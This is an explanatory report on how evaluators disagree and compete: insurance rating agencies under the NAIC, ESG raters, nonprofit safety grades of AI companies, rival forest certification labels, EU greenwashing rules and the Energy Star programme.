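The Pinpoint Policy Institute questioned whether the NAIC should judge rating agencies. It is a private organisation, its decisions are not subject to judicial review, and regulators hold its most consequential discussions behind closed doors. Pinpoint also argued that federal law forbids states to regulate the substance of ratings. Jake Garn, who chairs the group responsible for the draft, replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies how to rate and only wanted to be a better-informed user of their ratings. Insurers' associations supported the review, but some asked for written reasons and a chance to comment before the NAIC acts against an agency. In August the group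 told staff to revise the draft with PwC.

The NAIC is also a single point of failure. In mid-June 2026 intruders broke into its systems and gained access to data from the rating agencies, some of which stopped sending it their ratings. On 18 June it stopped converting ratings into risk categories, and it did not restore all the agencies' data feeds until August. Insurers could still get ratings from several agencies, but only the NAIC could convert them into the risk categories that set capital requirements. The interruption left its valuation office with a significant backlog, which the office expected to clear by the end of the year.

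## Ratings of responsible companies: ESG scores and AI safety grades

Investors can eventually check a bond's rating against whether the bond defaulted, but no comparable event shows whether a company is responsible. Raters have nevertheless sold ratings of corporate responsibility since the 1980s, and nonprofits now grade AI companies on their safety practices. Evaluation is decentralised in both fields.

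### What ESG raters sell

An environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating scores a company on matters such as emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. The first customers were specialists, including religious organisations that wanted to screen their investments. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) reports that by 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion between them had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account. Some companies also tie executives' pay or the terms of their loans to ESG measures.

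Credit rating agencies try to estimate roughly the same thing, the risk of default. ESG raters first have to decide what good performance means, and customers pay them partly for that interpretation. They also work with poorer data, because companies have much more freedom over what they report about their emissions or staff than about their finances.

Investors, rather than the rated companies, pay for ESG ratings. Berg and colleagues conclude that ratings shopping therefore does not arise. A company cannot suppress a bad score by declining to buy it, but it can still choose which score to print in its annual report.

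### How far six raters disagreed

Berg and colleagues compared six raters (KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics) on the 924 companies that all of them had rated in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies. Other raters scored some of the companies in Sustainalytics' top tenth below average.

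The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social issues and 0.53 for the environment. They differed even on public facts, such as whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, where the correlation was only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's tended to reach opposite conclusions.

### Opposite verdicts from the same file

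Two raters can disagree about a company even if they have identical information. Suppose both are rating a clothing company, and both call a company responsible if it scores at least 50 points. Rater A judges labour practices by staff turnover and gives the company 80 points for them because few workers leave. Rater B judges labour practices by court cases and gives it only 20 because many workers have sued. Rater B also counts lobbying, which Rater A ignores.

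| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 80 | 20 |
| Emissions | 70 | 70 |
| Lobbying | Not counted | 20 |
| Average | 75 | 37 |
| Verdict | Responsible | Not responsible |

The raters differ in scope, because only one counts lobbying, and in measurement, because they judge labour practices by different indicators. They could also have differed in weight, for example if one had counted emissions double.

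To separate these causes in real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and product safety, and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. A weighted sum of the categories reproduced 79% to 99% of the variation in scores, depending on the rater. They could then recalculate the scores as if all the raters used the same categories or the same weights, and see how much disagreement remained.

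Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split varied between pairs of raters. KLD and MSCI, which belong to the same company and probably use similar data, differed mostly in scope (81%). Moody's and Refinitiv were similar in scope and differed mostly in measurement (79%).

The exact percentages depend on the method used to split the disagreement. In the example, if Rater B switches to staff turnover first, its score rises by 20 points, and dropping lobbying then adds 18. If it drops lobbying first, that adds only 8, and the switch then adds 30. With a different method, Berg and colleagues found that scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight played a small role under both methods, and measurement was again the largest source of disagreement when they repeated the main analysis with 2017 data.

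### When one impression colours every score

A rater that scored a company well in one category also tended to score it well in others, which Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, even after they allowed for the company and the category.

One possible reason is that raters assign analysts to companies rather than to topics. An analyst who admires a company's climate policy may then judge its safety record more favorably. Another possible reason is that some raters don't give a good score on any question a company leaves blank, however well it performs. A company that answers long questionnaires carefully would then score well on every topic.

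The rater effect makes averaging a rater's category scores less reliable. Random errors in 20 categories would largely cancel out in the overall score, but an analyst's general liking for a company raises all 20 scores. Averaging across raters helps more, if their analysts don't share the same impressions.

### Errors or different values

Disagreement among raters can weaken a company's incentive to improve. Suppose that settling disputes with its workers would cost a company 30, and that a better score from any one rater would attract investment worth 10. If all six raters counted court cases, settling would bring in 60. If only two did, it would bring in 20, which is less than the cost, so the company would leave the disputes unsettled.

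Disagreement among raters also lets companies quote more flattering scores. If six raters' scores follow bell curves and each pair of raters has a correlation of 0.54, the highest of a company's six scores is on average 0.86 standard deviations above the mean. An average company could truthfully advertise a score higher than those of about 80% of its peers. With a correlation of 0.99, as for credit ratings, its best score would be higher than those of only about 55%. Advertising the best score misleads people who see only the advertisement, but not investors who subscribe to several raters.

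Investors want different things. One may care most about carbon and another about child labour, and a single score would hide that choice in a formula. Berg and colleagues accept that raters may legitimately differ in scope and weight, which together account for 44% of the disagreement. They regard the other 56%, which comes from measurement, as a problem because measurements should rest on facts that anyone can check.

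The division is less clean than these percentages suggest, because some disagreement over measurement also reflects values. For example, choosing between staff turnover and court cases as a measure is partly a judgement about what matters to workers. But differences in values cannot explain why raters disagree about who chairs a board.

With only one rater, such errors would have remained, but nobody could have seen them by comparing ratings. Most academic research on ESG had relied on KLD, whose scores, along with MSCI's, correlated least with those of other raters. Results based on KLD may therefore not hold with another rater's data, and researchers could discover this only because other raters existed.

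Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed standardising ESG ratings because this would discourage research into better measures and "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate. They also found that the scores, though noisy, contain useful information, especially about how ESG performance relates to stock returns.

### Paying clients and rewritten scores

Even when investors pay for ESG ratings, a rater can have a conflict of interest, because its owner may sell other services to the companies it rates. In 2019 Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo-Eiris, and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM's ratings business. *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) found that the two raters then gave higher scores to companies that were already paying clients of their new owners. The increase was larger for clients that did more business with the owner, and the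 inflated scores were less informative about later ESG news.

Raters can also change old scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared versions of Refinitiv's historical ratings downloaded at different times and found widespread changes. Companies with higher scores had performed better on the stock market in the rewritten data, but not in the original data.

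Investors can't judge a rater's record from scores it has since changed, even if it had good reasons to change them, such as correcting an error or applying an improved method to earlier years. American credit rating agencies must publish their past ratings, which makes such changes easier to detect.

### Regulating raters without choosing a method

Since July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2024/3005 has required ESG raters operating in the European Union to obtain authorisation or another form of official recognition. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. Raters must disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest, and those that combine environmental, social and governance scores must state the weight of each. The authorities may not interfere with the methods. American law similarly forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings.

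The rule on weights addresses the smallest source of disagreement that Berg and colleagues found. Disclosing methods and data sources is more useful because it can help investors trace differences in measurement. Berg and colleagues had also proposed that regulators harmonise what companies report and require raters to map their data to common categories. Investors could then replace one rater's figures on, say, water use with another's, and raters would have to compete on the quality of their measurements.

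The regulation also bars an ESG rater from selling consulting, audits or credit ratings itself. Another company in the same corporate group may still sell them, so the rule does not fully remove the conflict that Li and colleagues studied. Britain has passed legislation under which its Financial Conduct Authority is due to begin regulating ESG raters in June 2028.

### Grades for AI companies

The best-known grades of AI companies' safety practices come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, ranging from models' results on safety benchmarks to companies' protection of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute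 averaged the experts' grades within each domain and weighted the domains equally.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, takes a narrower approach and scores companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has stated the maximum risk it will accept.

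| Company | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Its July 2026 grade for frameworks | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C− | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | D− | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | D− | Not scored |
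| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | Not scored |

The numbers in brackets use a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. Small differences can change a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one sentence in the institute's report gives it a C+.

Stelling and colleagues also scored seven companies outside the institute's index, from G42 at 24% to Cohere at 8%. The median for all 12 companies was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after several companies revised their frameworks.

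Percentages from different graders are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence once gave Google DeepMind 75% for its response to a government request for safety policies, while SaferAI gave the company's framework 20%. Other projects judge different things. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) awards or withholds a point for each promise. An index from Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future* (2026), tests how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but does not grade companies' management.

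### How far the AI grades agree

The institute and SaferAI largely agree about which companies are ahead. They have five companies in common, which make ten pairs. In December 2025 the institute gave the two companies different overall grades in eight of those pairs, and SaferAI's scores put the same company ahead in seven of the eight. In the remaining pair, the institute graded Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI scored it one percentage point below Meta.

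That exception arises mainly because the graders assessed different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) gave Google DeepMind and Meta the same D+ for their frameworks, but Google DeepMind did better in most other domains. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only commitments in the frameworks, while other graders also counted safety research and reports on individual models.

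Graders still differ when they look at similar subjects. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the grading project AI Lab Watch, gave xAI 28% for sharing information about risks and Google DeepMind 13%. That month the institute gave Google DeepMind a B for information sharing and xAI a C+. The institute's category was broader, so scope may explain part of this difference too.

Changing the weights would hardly affect the top of the institute's July 2026 ranking, because each of the top three companies scored at least as high in every domain as the company immediately below it. The choice of domains matters more further down. Without the domain on current harms, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whereas it now ranks clearly behind them. The institute had just added indicators on major incidents and military use to that domain, so xAI's fall from fourth place to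 seventh may partly reflect the new indicators.

Consistently high grades might mean that a company is better at everything, or that experts who like one part of its work grade the rest generously. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, which makes such generosity hard to detect from outside. SaferAI publishes a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for every company and criterion.

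The graders also share evidence. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and material on frameworks, as well as AI Lab Watch's record of safety research. The institute's experts did their own scoring, but its grades are not fully independent of SaferAI's.

### Funding, ties and better paperwork

The AI companies don't pay the institute or SaferAI for their grades, so neither grader risks losing a fee by being strict. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. But Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led an early investment round in Anthropic, the company with the highest grade. Using outside experts limits the influence such a tie could have, although the institute selects both the experts and the evidence they see.

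SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The framework then came third of the 12, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. An evaluator that helps write a document is poorly placed to judge it, though this framework may have scored well simply because SaferAI knows what a good one should contain. The EU bars ESG raters from consulting because of similar conflicts of interest, but no equivalent rule covers the graders of AI companies.

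The institute's index also includes one indicator that gives companies credit for answering its own survey and another for endorsing a call the institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. If experts weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, these two would determine about 3% of the overall grade.

A larger weakness is that both graders depend on what companies choose to disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's latest survey, and xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. The institute cannot verify companies' claims or assess some important practices, such as how much they spend protecting their models from theft.

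Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's method also rewards a company for promising a safeguard, even if the safeguard is poorly designed or the company breaks its promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without an accompanying safety report, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A company could therefore game its score by writing a better document.

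The institute's broader index catches some of these gaps. Its experts considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that restricted criticism by a former employee. Documents still have a large effect on grades, however. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C to B−, and experts praised its detailed definitions and thresholds. Over the same period, the company weakened its commitment to pause development unilaterally, which one expert said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

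## Forest certification and the spread of rival environmental labels

Someone buying a plank cannot see whether the loggers cleared a hillside, polluted a stream or ignored the people who lived nearby. Since the 1990s, forest owners have been able to choose among rival labels to show buyers. Environmental groups helped found one, and timber companies and landowners started the others. Competition among the labels offers some evidence on whether rival evaluators lower one another's standards.

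### An environmental label and its industry rivals

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments failed to agree on a binding convention to protect forests. In 1993 a coalition that included Greenpeace and WWF set up the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) to certify well-managed forests. In 1994 the American timber industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility (Fischer and Lyon, *Competing Environmental Labels*, 2014).

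In Europe, associations of small landowners created a rival to the FSC, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) reports that owners in countries such as Finland, Sweden and Germany found the FSC's annual audits impractical because many of them do not harvest every year. They also worried that environmental groups with little knowledge of forestry dominated the FSC. The PEFC is an umbrella body that endorses national schemes, now including SFI.

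A rival to any first label can offer an easier standard if few producers can meet the original, or a stricter one if the original is so easy to meet that it changes little. American builders face a similar choice between LEED, a nonprofit's standard for green buildings, and Green Globes, a weaker standard that a coalition of industry groups promotes.

The FSC's members vote in three equally powerful chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests. Within each chamber, members from richer and poorer countries also have equal weight. Changes to the rules need a supermajority, so timber companies cannot change them alone. In PEFC, forest owners' interests have carried more weight.

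By 2012 the FSC had certified 143 million hectares, and SFI and the other schemes under PEFC had certified 232 million. Neither had reached much of the tropics, where deforestation had prompted the campaign for a convention. Most producers in developing countries could not afford certification, and few of their local customers wanted it.

### What each label demands of a logger

The FSC's American standard and the SFI standard cover many of the same subjects but differ greatly in how much freedom they give forest managers. The table shows some of their requirements in the mid-2010s.

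| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning forest over to other uses | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | No specific policy |
| Protected areas | Conserve or restore a representative share of natural ecosystems | No specific policy |
| Indigenous peoples | Obtain their free, prior and informed consent | Consult them and adopt a written policy of respect for their rights |
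| Threatened species | Survey for them, or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |
| Public consultation | On public and private land | On public land |

The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) was more demanding than the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) about training workers, using more of each felled tree and managing the visual impact of logging. Companies might do some of this without a label, and the rest improves the reputation of the whole industry. The FSC's additional requirements were more likely to cost a company money.

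### Whether rivalry lowered standards

Environmental groups tried to discredit the industry schemes. In May 2005 several of them bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* calling SFI "a historic greenwashing effort". They also published detailed comparisons of the labels, hoping retailers and governments would reject the weaker ones.

Overdevest and Zeitlin, drawing on Overdevest's earlier research, found that the industry schemes improved. At first these schemes had no independent audits, did not consult outside groups and did not regularly revise their standards. By 2010 they had moved closer to the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) on all three points. A furniture retailer that feared a campaign against its shops would press its suppliers for credible certification, and the suppliers' associations then had to make their own label acceptable to the retailer.

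The FSC also learned from the comparisons that PEFC was cheaper for small landowners. It simplified its procedures for them and let them obtain certification as a group. WWF, which had helped to found the FSC and so had little reason to favor PEFC, concluded in 2011 that PEFC's revised international standard had come much closer to a code of good practice that the FSC endorses.

These improvements concern how the schemes are run and checked. Their rules for loggers changed in a different way, which is clear only if we separate how many issues a standard covers from how strictly it treats them. For example, one rule might require managers to have a plan for clear-cutting (felling every tree in an area), while another limits each clear-cut to a fixed size. Both rules cover clear-cutting, but only the second gives the manager no discretion.

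The range of issues covered by the FSC's American standard and by SFI hardly changed between 2008 and 2016. Their strictness changed mainly in 2010, when at least one scheme revised its rules on 27 of 48 important issues. On 18 of these, requirements increased and the gap between the schemes widened, usually because the FSC added ecological rules where it was already stricter. The schemes moved in opposite directions on three issues, and the FSC moved closer to SFI on two by dropping requirements. There was no issue on which both schemes became more lenient. In 2015 SFI narrowed the gap slightly by tightening its rules on plantations, chemicals and tribal land.

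The written rules are therefore little evidence of a race to the bottom, though they don't establish that rivalry raised standards. There was no comparable forest industry in which the FSC was the only certification scheme, and campaigners and retailers might have pushed it to tighten its rules even without a competitor. The schemes also developed differently from country to country. *Local or universal principles* describes how the FSC and PEFC in Finland came to adopt similar criteria on forest management and human rights.

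Overdevest and Zeitlin think the competition could easily have become a race to the bottom if nobody had compared the labels in public. Government purchasing agencies were among those comparing them, and several governments, including those of Germany, Britain and Japan, accept private certification as evidence that the wood they buy is legal or sustainable. S&P's entry into insurance ratings with stricter standards also depended on customers who could distinguish between rating agencies.

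### One standard, competing auditors

The FSC sets global principles, which its national and regional chapters adapt to local conditions. Accredited auditing firms, rather than the FSC itself, check forests against these principles. The firms compete for this work, and the forest owner chooses and pays the auditor.

Environmental groups' votes in the FSC do not protect it from the conflict of interest that arises when forest owners pay their own auditors. An owner can look for a lenient auditor even if there is no rival label and the FSC's written standard is strict. Researchers have tested how such payments affect honesty in experiments with pollution auditors.

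The FSC's main safeguard is public disclosure. Auditors do a full audit every five years and a shorter one each year, and they interview forest workers, neighbours and local organisations. They must publish a summary of each audit, including the breaches they found, and activists use these summaries to monitor both the forests and the auditors.

Overdevest and Zeitlin criticise the FSC for failing to pool and compare audit results. Pooling would help it learn which forestry practices work best. It could also reveal an auditor that consistently found fewer breaches than others did in similar forests.

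Most comparisons of the labels rely on their written standards, and the evidence from the forests themselves is mixed. In Sweden, which has one of the world's largest areas of certified forest, official inventory data show that certifying private owners outside the timber industry improved none of three environmental outcomes. *A Multi-Level Approach for Assessing the Trends and Impacts of Forest Certification* (Kadam, 2022) found that both the FSC and SFI were associated with better environmental outcomes, though with limits.

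This kind of association can arise even if a label changes nothing. An owner who already leaves a wide strip of trees beside each stream can get a label at little expense, so certified forests may look better because careful owners are more likely to apply. The Swedish estimates are more informative about cause because the researchers used methods intended to isolate the effect of certification. But they cover one type of owner in a country with fairly strong environmental laws, which leave less for certification to improve.

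### How two accurate labels can do less good than one

A second label might not help even if audits were perfect. Fischer and Lyon modelled a market in which buyers understand every label and no company cheats. Each labelling organisation sets its own standard, whereas in Lerner and Tirole's model companies chose among certifiers whose standards were fixed. A nongovernmental organisation (NGO) tries to maximise total environmental improvement, and an industry association tries to maximise total profit.

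In the model's main worked example, a company that improves its environmental performance by *s* units can charge an extra ln(1 + *s*), so each further unit adds less to the price. The improvement costs the company θ · *s*. The unit cost θ differs between companies and is spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. Without a label, buyers cannot see who has improved, so nobody does. If there is one label with a standard of *s*, a company adopts it when

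ln(1 + s) > θ · s.

The NGO has to weigh the improvement each company makes against the number of companies that take part. With a standard of 5, it would attract 258 of 1,000 companies, for a total improvement of about 1,292 units. With a standard of 15, it would attract only 85, for a total of 1,273. The total is highest at a standard of 9. If the industry association has the only label, it prefers a standard of 2.16, because this is more profitable for its members as a whole.

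| Labels on offer | Standard | Companies using it, out of 1,000 | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGO label alone | 9 | 156 | 1,403 |
| Industry label alone | 2.16 | 432 | 935 |
| Both: NGO label | 9 | 84 | 756 |
| Both: industry label | 1.53 | 423 | 646 |

When both labels are available, some companies switch from the NGO label to the industry label. A company with a unit cost of 0.2, for example, would accept the NGO label if it were the only one, but it earns an extra 0.50 with that label and 0.62 with the industry label. The companies with the lowest costs stay with the NGO. This leaves the industry association with only higher-cost companies, so it lowers its standard from 2.16 to 1.53 to suit them.

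When a weaker label joins the NGO label, 72 companies in every 1,000 switch to it, and each improves by about 7.5 units less. Another 351 companies that would have done nothing now improve by about 1.5 units each. The loss and the gain are equal, so the weaker label has no net effect on the environment. Fischer and Lyon prove that this happens whenever companies' costs are evenly spread.

In this example, the second label needs to attract almost five new companies for each one it takes from the NGO. It may attract more or fewer if costs are not evenly spread, and the NGO may change its standard in response.

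### When a second label helps

In Fischer and Lyon's simulations, a second label tended to do harm when most companies had similar costs or could improve cheaply. In those cases, much of the industry would have adopted the NGO label if it had been the only one, and the rival label mainly gave those companies an easier option.

The second label's effect also depended on buyers' preferences. In one simulation, a product with one unit of improvement earned 65% of the price premium for a product with four units, so companies had little reason to go further. When the second label was added, the NGO label's share fell from 80% of companies to 20%, even though the NGO relaxed its standard, and total environmental benefits fell sharply. In another simulation with the same costs, one unit earned only 32% of the premium for four. In that case, the second label increased total benefits, although the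 NGO label's share fell from 16% to 5%.

A second label was also useful when a few companies could improve cheaply and most could not. An NGO running the only label would have to choose between a strict standard that suited those few and a weak one that suited the rest. If a rival label served the companies with higher costs, the NGO could keep its own standard strict. Fischer and Lyon suggest that competing labels may therefore help while only a few specialists know how to produce cleanly, but do harm once most of the industry has learned.

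The effect of adding a second label also depends on which label the market already has. In the model, adding an NGO label to an existing industry label always helps the environment, because the NGO enters only if it can reduce the damage. In the worked example, total improvement rises from 935 to 1,403. In American forestry the industry label came second, and in that case the model allows the new label to help or harm the environment. The industry's profits are higher with both labels than with either one alone, so its association has a reason to add a label whatever the effect on forests.

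The NGO label does well in these comparisons partly because the model's NGO chooses the standard that does the most good overall. If it set a standard of 25, only 30 companies in 1,000 would adopt the label, and their total improvement of 758 would be less than the industry label achieves alone. *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, a reply to Lyon from the trade publication Trellis, makes the related point that stricter nonprofit labels do not always have the greatest impact.

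Heyes and Martin (2018), in *Inefficient NGO labels*, analysed competition between broad labels, such as one for sustainability, and narrow ones, such as one for bird-friendly products. They found that NGOs competing for companies offer the wrong set of labels, and that an established NGO may narrow its own label to keep a rival out.

Fischer and Lyon did not test their model on real labels. In all their simulations, the industry association loosens its standard when it faces an NGO label, but in forestry SFI and PEFC tightened many of their standards. The model leaves out NGO campaigns against the industry label. In forestry, such campaigns made a weak label less valuable to the companies that used it, which may explain the difference.

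### When buyers cannot tell the labels apart

Most shoppers know far less about labels than the buyers in that model. According to Fischer and Lyon's summary, Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) found that when consumers are unsure what standard a label represents, competition between labels can cause confusion that undermines the value of labelling.

Suppose buyers think a label is equally likely to be strict, so that only green products can carry it, or worthless, so that any product can. A company with a poor reputation puts the label on its detergent, which buyers had thought had a 10% chance of being green. If they knew the label was strict, they would be certain the detergent was green. Because they don't know, they raise their estimate only to 18%, since such a company is much more likely to have obtained a worthless label than to have earned a strict one.

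More labels make the problem worse. If buyers cannot tell the labels apart and each company shows any label it can get, the estimate rises only to 11% with three such labels. With five, it stays close to 10%, because almost any company could find at least one worthless label. A company that has improved its detergent gains almost nothing from a label, so it has little reason to pay for an audit.

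An earlier model by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak (2009), which Fischer and Lyon also describe, had two companies and let only one use each label. Adding a second label always improved environmental protection when buyers understood both labels, but reduced it when buyers could not tell which was stricter.

### Europe's minimum requirements for labels

The European Commission counted 230 environmental labels in the European Union and found that almost half had very weak verification or none. It also found that more than half of companies' environmental claims were vague, misleading or unfounded. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, cites these figures in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* (2026).

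The EU's Directive 2024/825 took effect on 27 September 2026, according to *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026). Companies may no longer use general terms such as "green" or "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate excellent environmental performance. The directive also bans sustainability labels that have neither a certification scheme nor a public authority behind them, so a company can no longer design a leaf logo and award it to its own products.

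To qualify, a certification scheme must be open on fair terms to every company that can meet its requirements, and its owner must consult experts and other interested groups when writing those requirements. The scheme must publish its terms and be able to withdraw the label from a company that breaks the rules. An auditor independent of both the company and the scheme's owner must check compliance.

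These conditions are similar to the changes that campaigners and retailers had pressed the timber industry's schemes to make. They cover how a scheme works, but the directive does not set a minimum environmental performance for all labels. A strict forest label and a lenient one can both qualify if independent auditors check them. The directive also does not forbid companies to pay their auditors. The EU has had its own public Ecolabel since 1992, but lawmakers did not make it the only one.

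The Commission had planned to go further with the Green Claims Directive, which it proposed in March 2023. The directive would have required an accredited independent body to check environmental claims before companies published them. Some claims would also have needed an analysis of the product's life cycle, from raw materials to disposal. New private labels would have needed official approval, and their operators would have had to show that the labels added something to existing ones.

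Negotiations stalled in June 2025, when the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal and the next round of talks was cancelled, according to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*. The proposal remained officially pending until 4 November 2026, when the Commission listed it for withdrawal in its 2027 work programme. The Austrian business lobby WKÖ (2026), which reported the withdrawal with approval, had objected to the cost and delay of the checks and argued that companies would have stopped making claims or taken products off the shelves.

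The withdrawal leaves companies without a common method for proving specific claims. Gros (2026) warned of this gap in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* in August, before the ban on vague claims took effect. The withdrawal also leaves the market open to new labels, which do not have to be stricter than existing ones or measure anything new.

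## Energy Star: one government label

The European Union left its public Ecolabel to compete with private ones. In the United States, the best-known energy-efficiency label is the federal government's Energy Star. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1992 for computers and monitors, and it now covers more than 70 kinds of product, as well as homes, offices and factories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026).

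### How a product earns the label

The label is voluntary, and a product either has it or does not. For most of the programme's history, EPA has set the thresholds and the Department of Energy has developed the tests. EPA consults manufacturers, retailers and environmental groups before it decides. To qualify, a large appliance must use a set percentage less energy than the federal maximum for a model of its size and design. For refrigerators, that percentage was 10% until 2004, 15% until April 2008 and 20% for some years after that (Houde 2022, *Bunching with the Stars*).

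EPA has to keep raising the threshold, because the label doesn't help shoppers choose between products if nearly all of them carry it. EPA typically reviews a threshold once labelled products make up half the market. For home appliances, it may do so every three years or when the labelled share reaches about 35%. It usually gives a year's notice of a change, and models that miss the new threshold lose the label. About half of the refrigerator models on the American market lost it in 2008.

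Many other bodies rely on the label. Federal agencies must generally buy products that carry it or a similar designation from the Department of Energy. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) reports that 133 utility programmes and 44 state programmes offered rebates on Energy Star refrigerators in 2010. The average rebate was $104. None of these programmes had to write its own standard, and a manufacturer could qualify for all of them with one label. EPA estimates that Energy Star participants saved $42 billion on energy bills in 2020, when the two agencies spent about $38 million on the programme.

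### The petrol-powered alarm clock

In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, began covertly testing the label. Its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010).

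| Invented product | What should have raised doubts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm clock | It ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator | Approved |
| Room air cleaner | The website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached | Approved in 11 days |
| Geothermal heat pump | It was at least 20% more efficient than similar labelled products | Approved without questions |
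| Dehumidifier | It was 20% more efficient than the best labelled model | Approved after the "company" confirmed the figure by e-mail |
| Ventilating fan | The designated testing institute had no record of it | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | It had no certificate from a designated laboratory | Rejected |

The application described the alarm clock as "surprisingly quiet". EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system flagged applications for human review only if the energy figures looked odd.

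For most products, manufacturers supplied those figures and nobody checked them. The trade publication ACHR News reported that EPA had accepted manufacturers' data to avoid a bottleneck that would keep efficient products off the market. Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials rejected the fan after contacting the outside body, but they took the fake company's word that the air cleaner met a safety standard. The application forms warned that lying to the government was a crime, but cited the wrong part of the US Code.

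Two agencies ran the programme at the time, but this made no difference to the result. Each agency handled its own product categories, so a product needed approval from only one of them. EPA approved 12 of the 16 products it oversaw, and the Department of Energy approved three of its four.

Officials also counted on manufacturers to test one another's products and report cheats. This sometimes worked, as when the Department of Energy ordered LG to remove the label from some refrigerators after competitors complained about its testing. But competitors could not expose the fake alarm clock this way, because there was no product to buy and test. Real companies tried to order from two of the fake firms after finding them on Energy Star's list of partners.

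GAO tested how easily a dishonest company could get into the program, not how many real manufacturers were lying. There is some evidence that few were. EPA's inspector general had bought and tested labelled products the year before, and *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reports that almost all of them met the standard and most exceeded it.

### One standard, many checkers

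Since 2011 EPA has required an independent certifier to approve every product's test results before the product can carry the label. Previously, a form and an e-mail were enough. EPA still sets the standard, but more than 20 certifiers and 500 laboratories now check products against it, according to ENERGY STAR, the programme's website. Manufacturers can use their own laboratories if someone supervises the tests, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* explains.

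Each year the certifiers also retest at least 5% to 20% of the products already on sale, depending on the category. EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certifiers choose the rest at random. In 2023 they completed tests on 1,218 models and found that 94% complied, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024).

It is hard to say whether compliance has improved. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) carried an industry certification body's announcement that 97.2% of its products had complied in 2012, four percentage points above the programme's average. That average was therefore about 93%, almost the same as in 2023. There is no comparable figure from before 2011, and the inspector general's results leave little room for a large improvement. The rate may also understate compliance among labelled products as a whole, because EPA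 can direct tests towards products it suspects.

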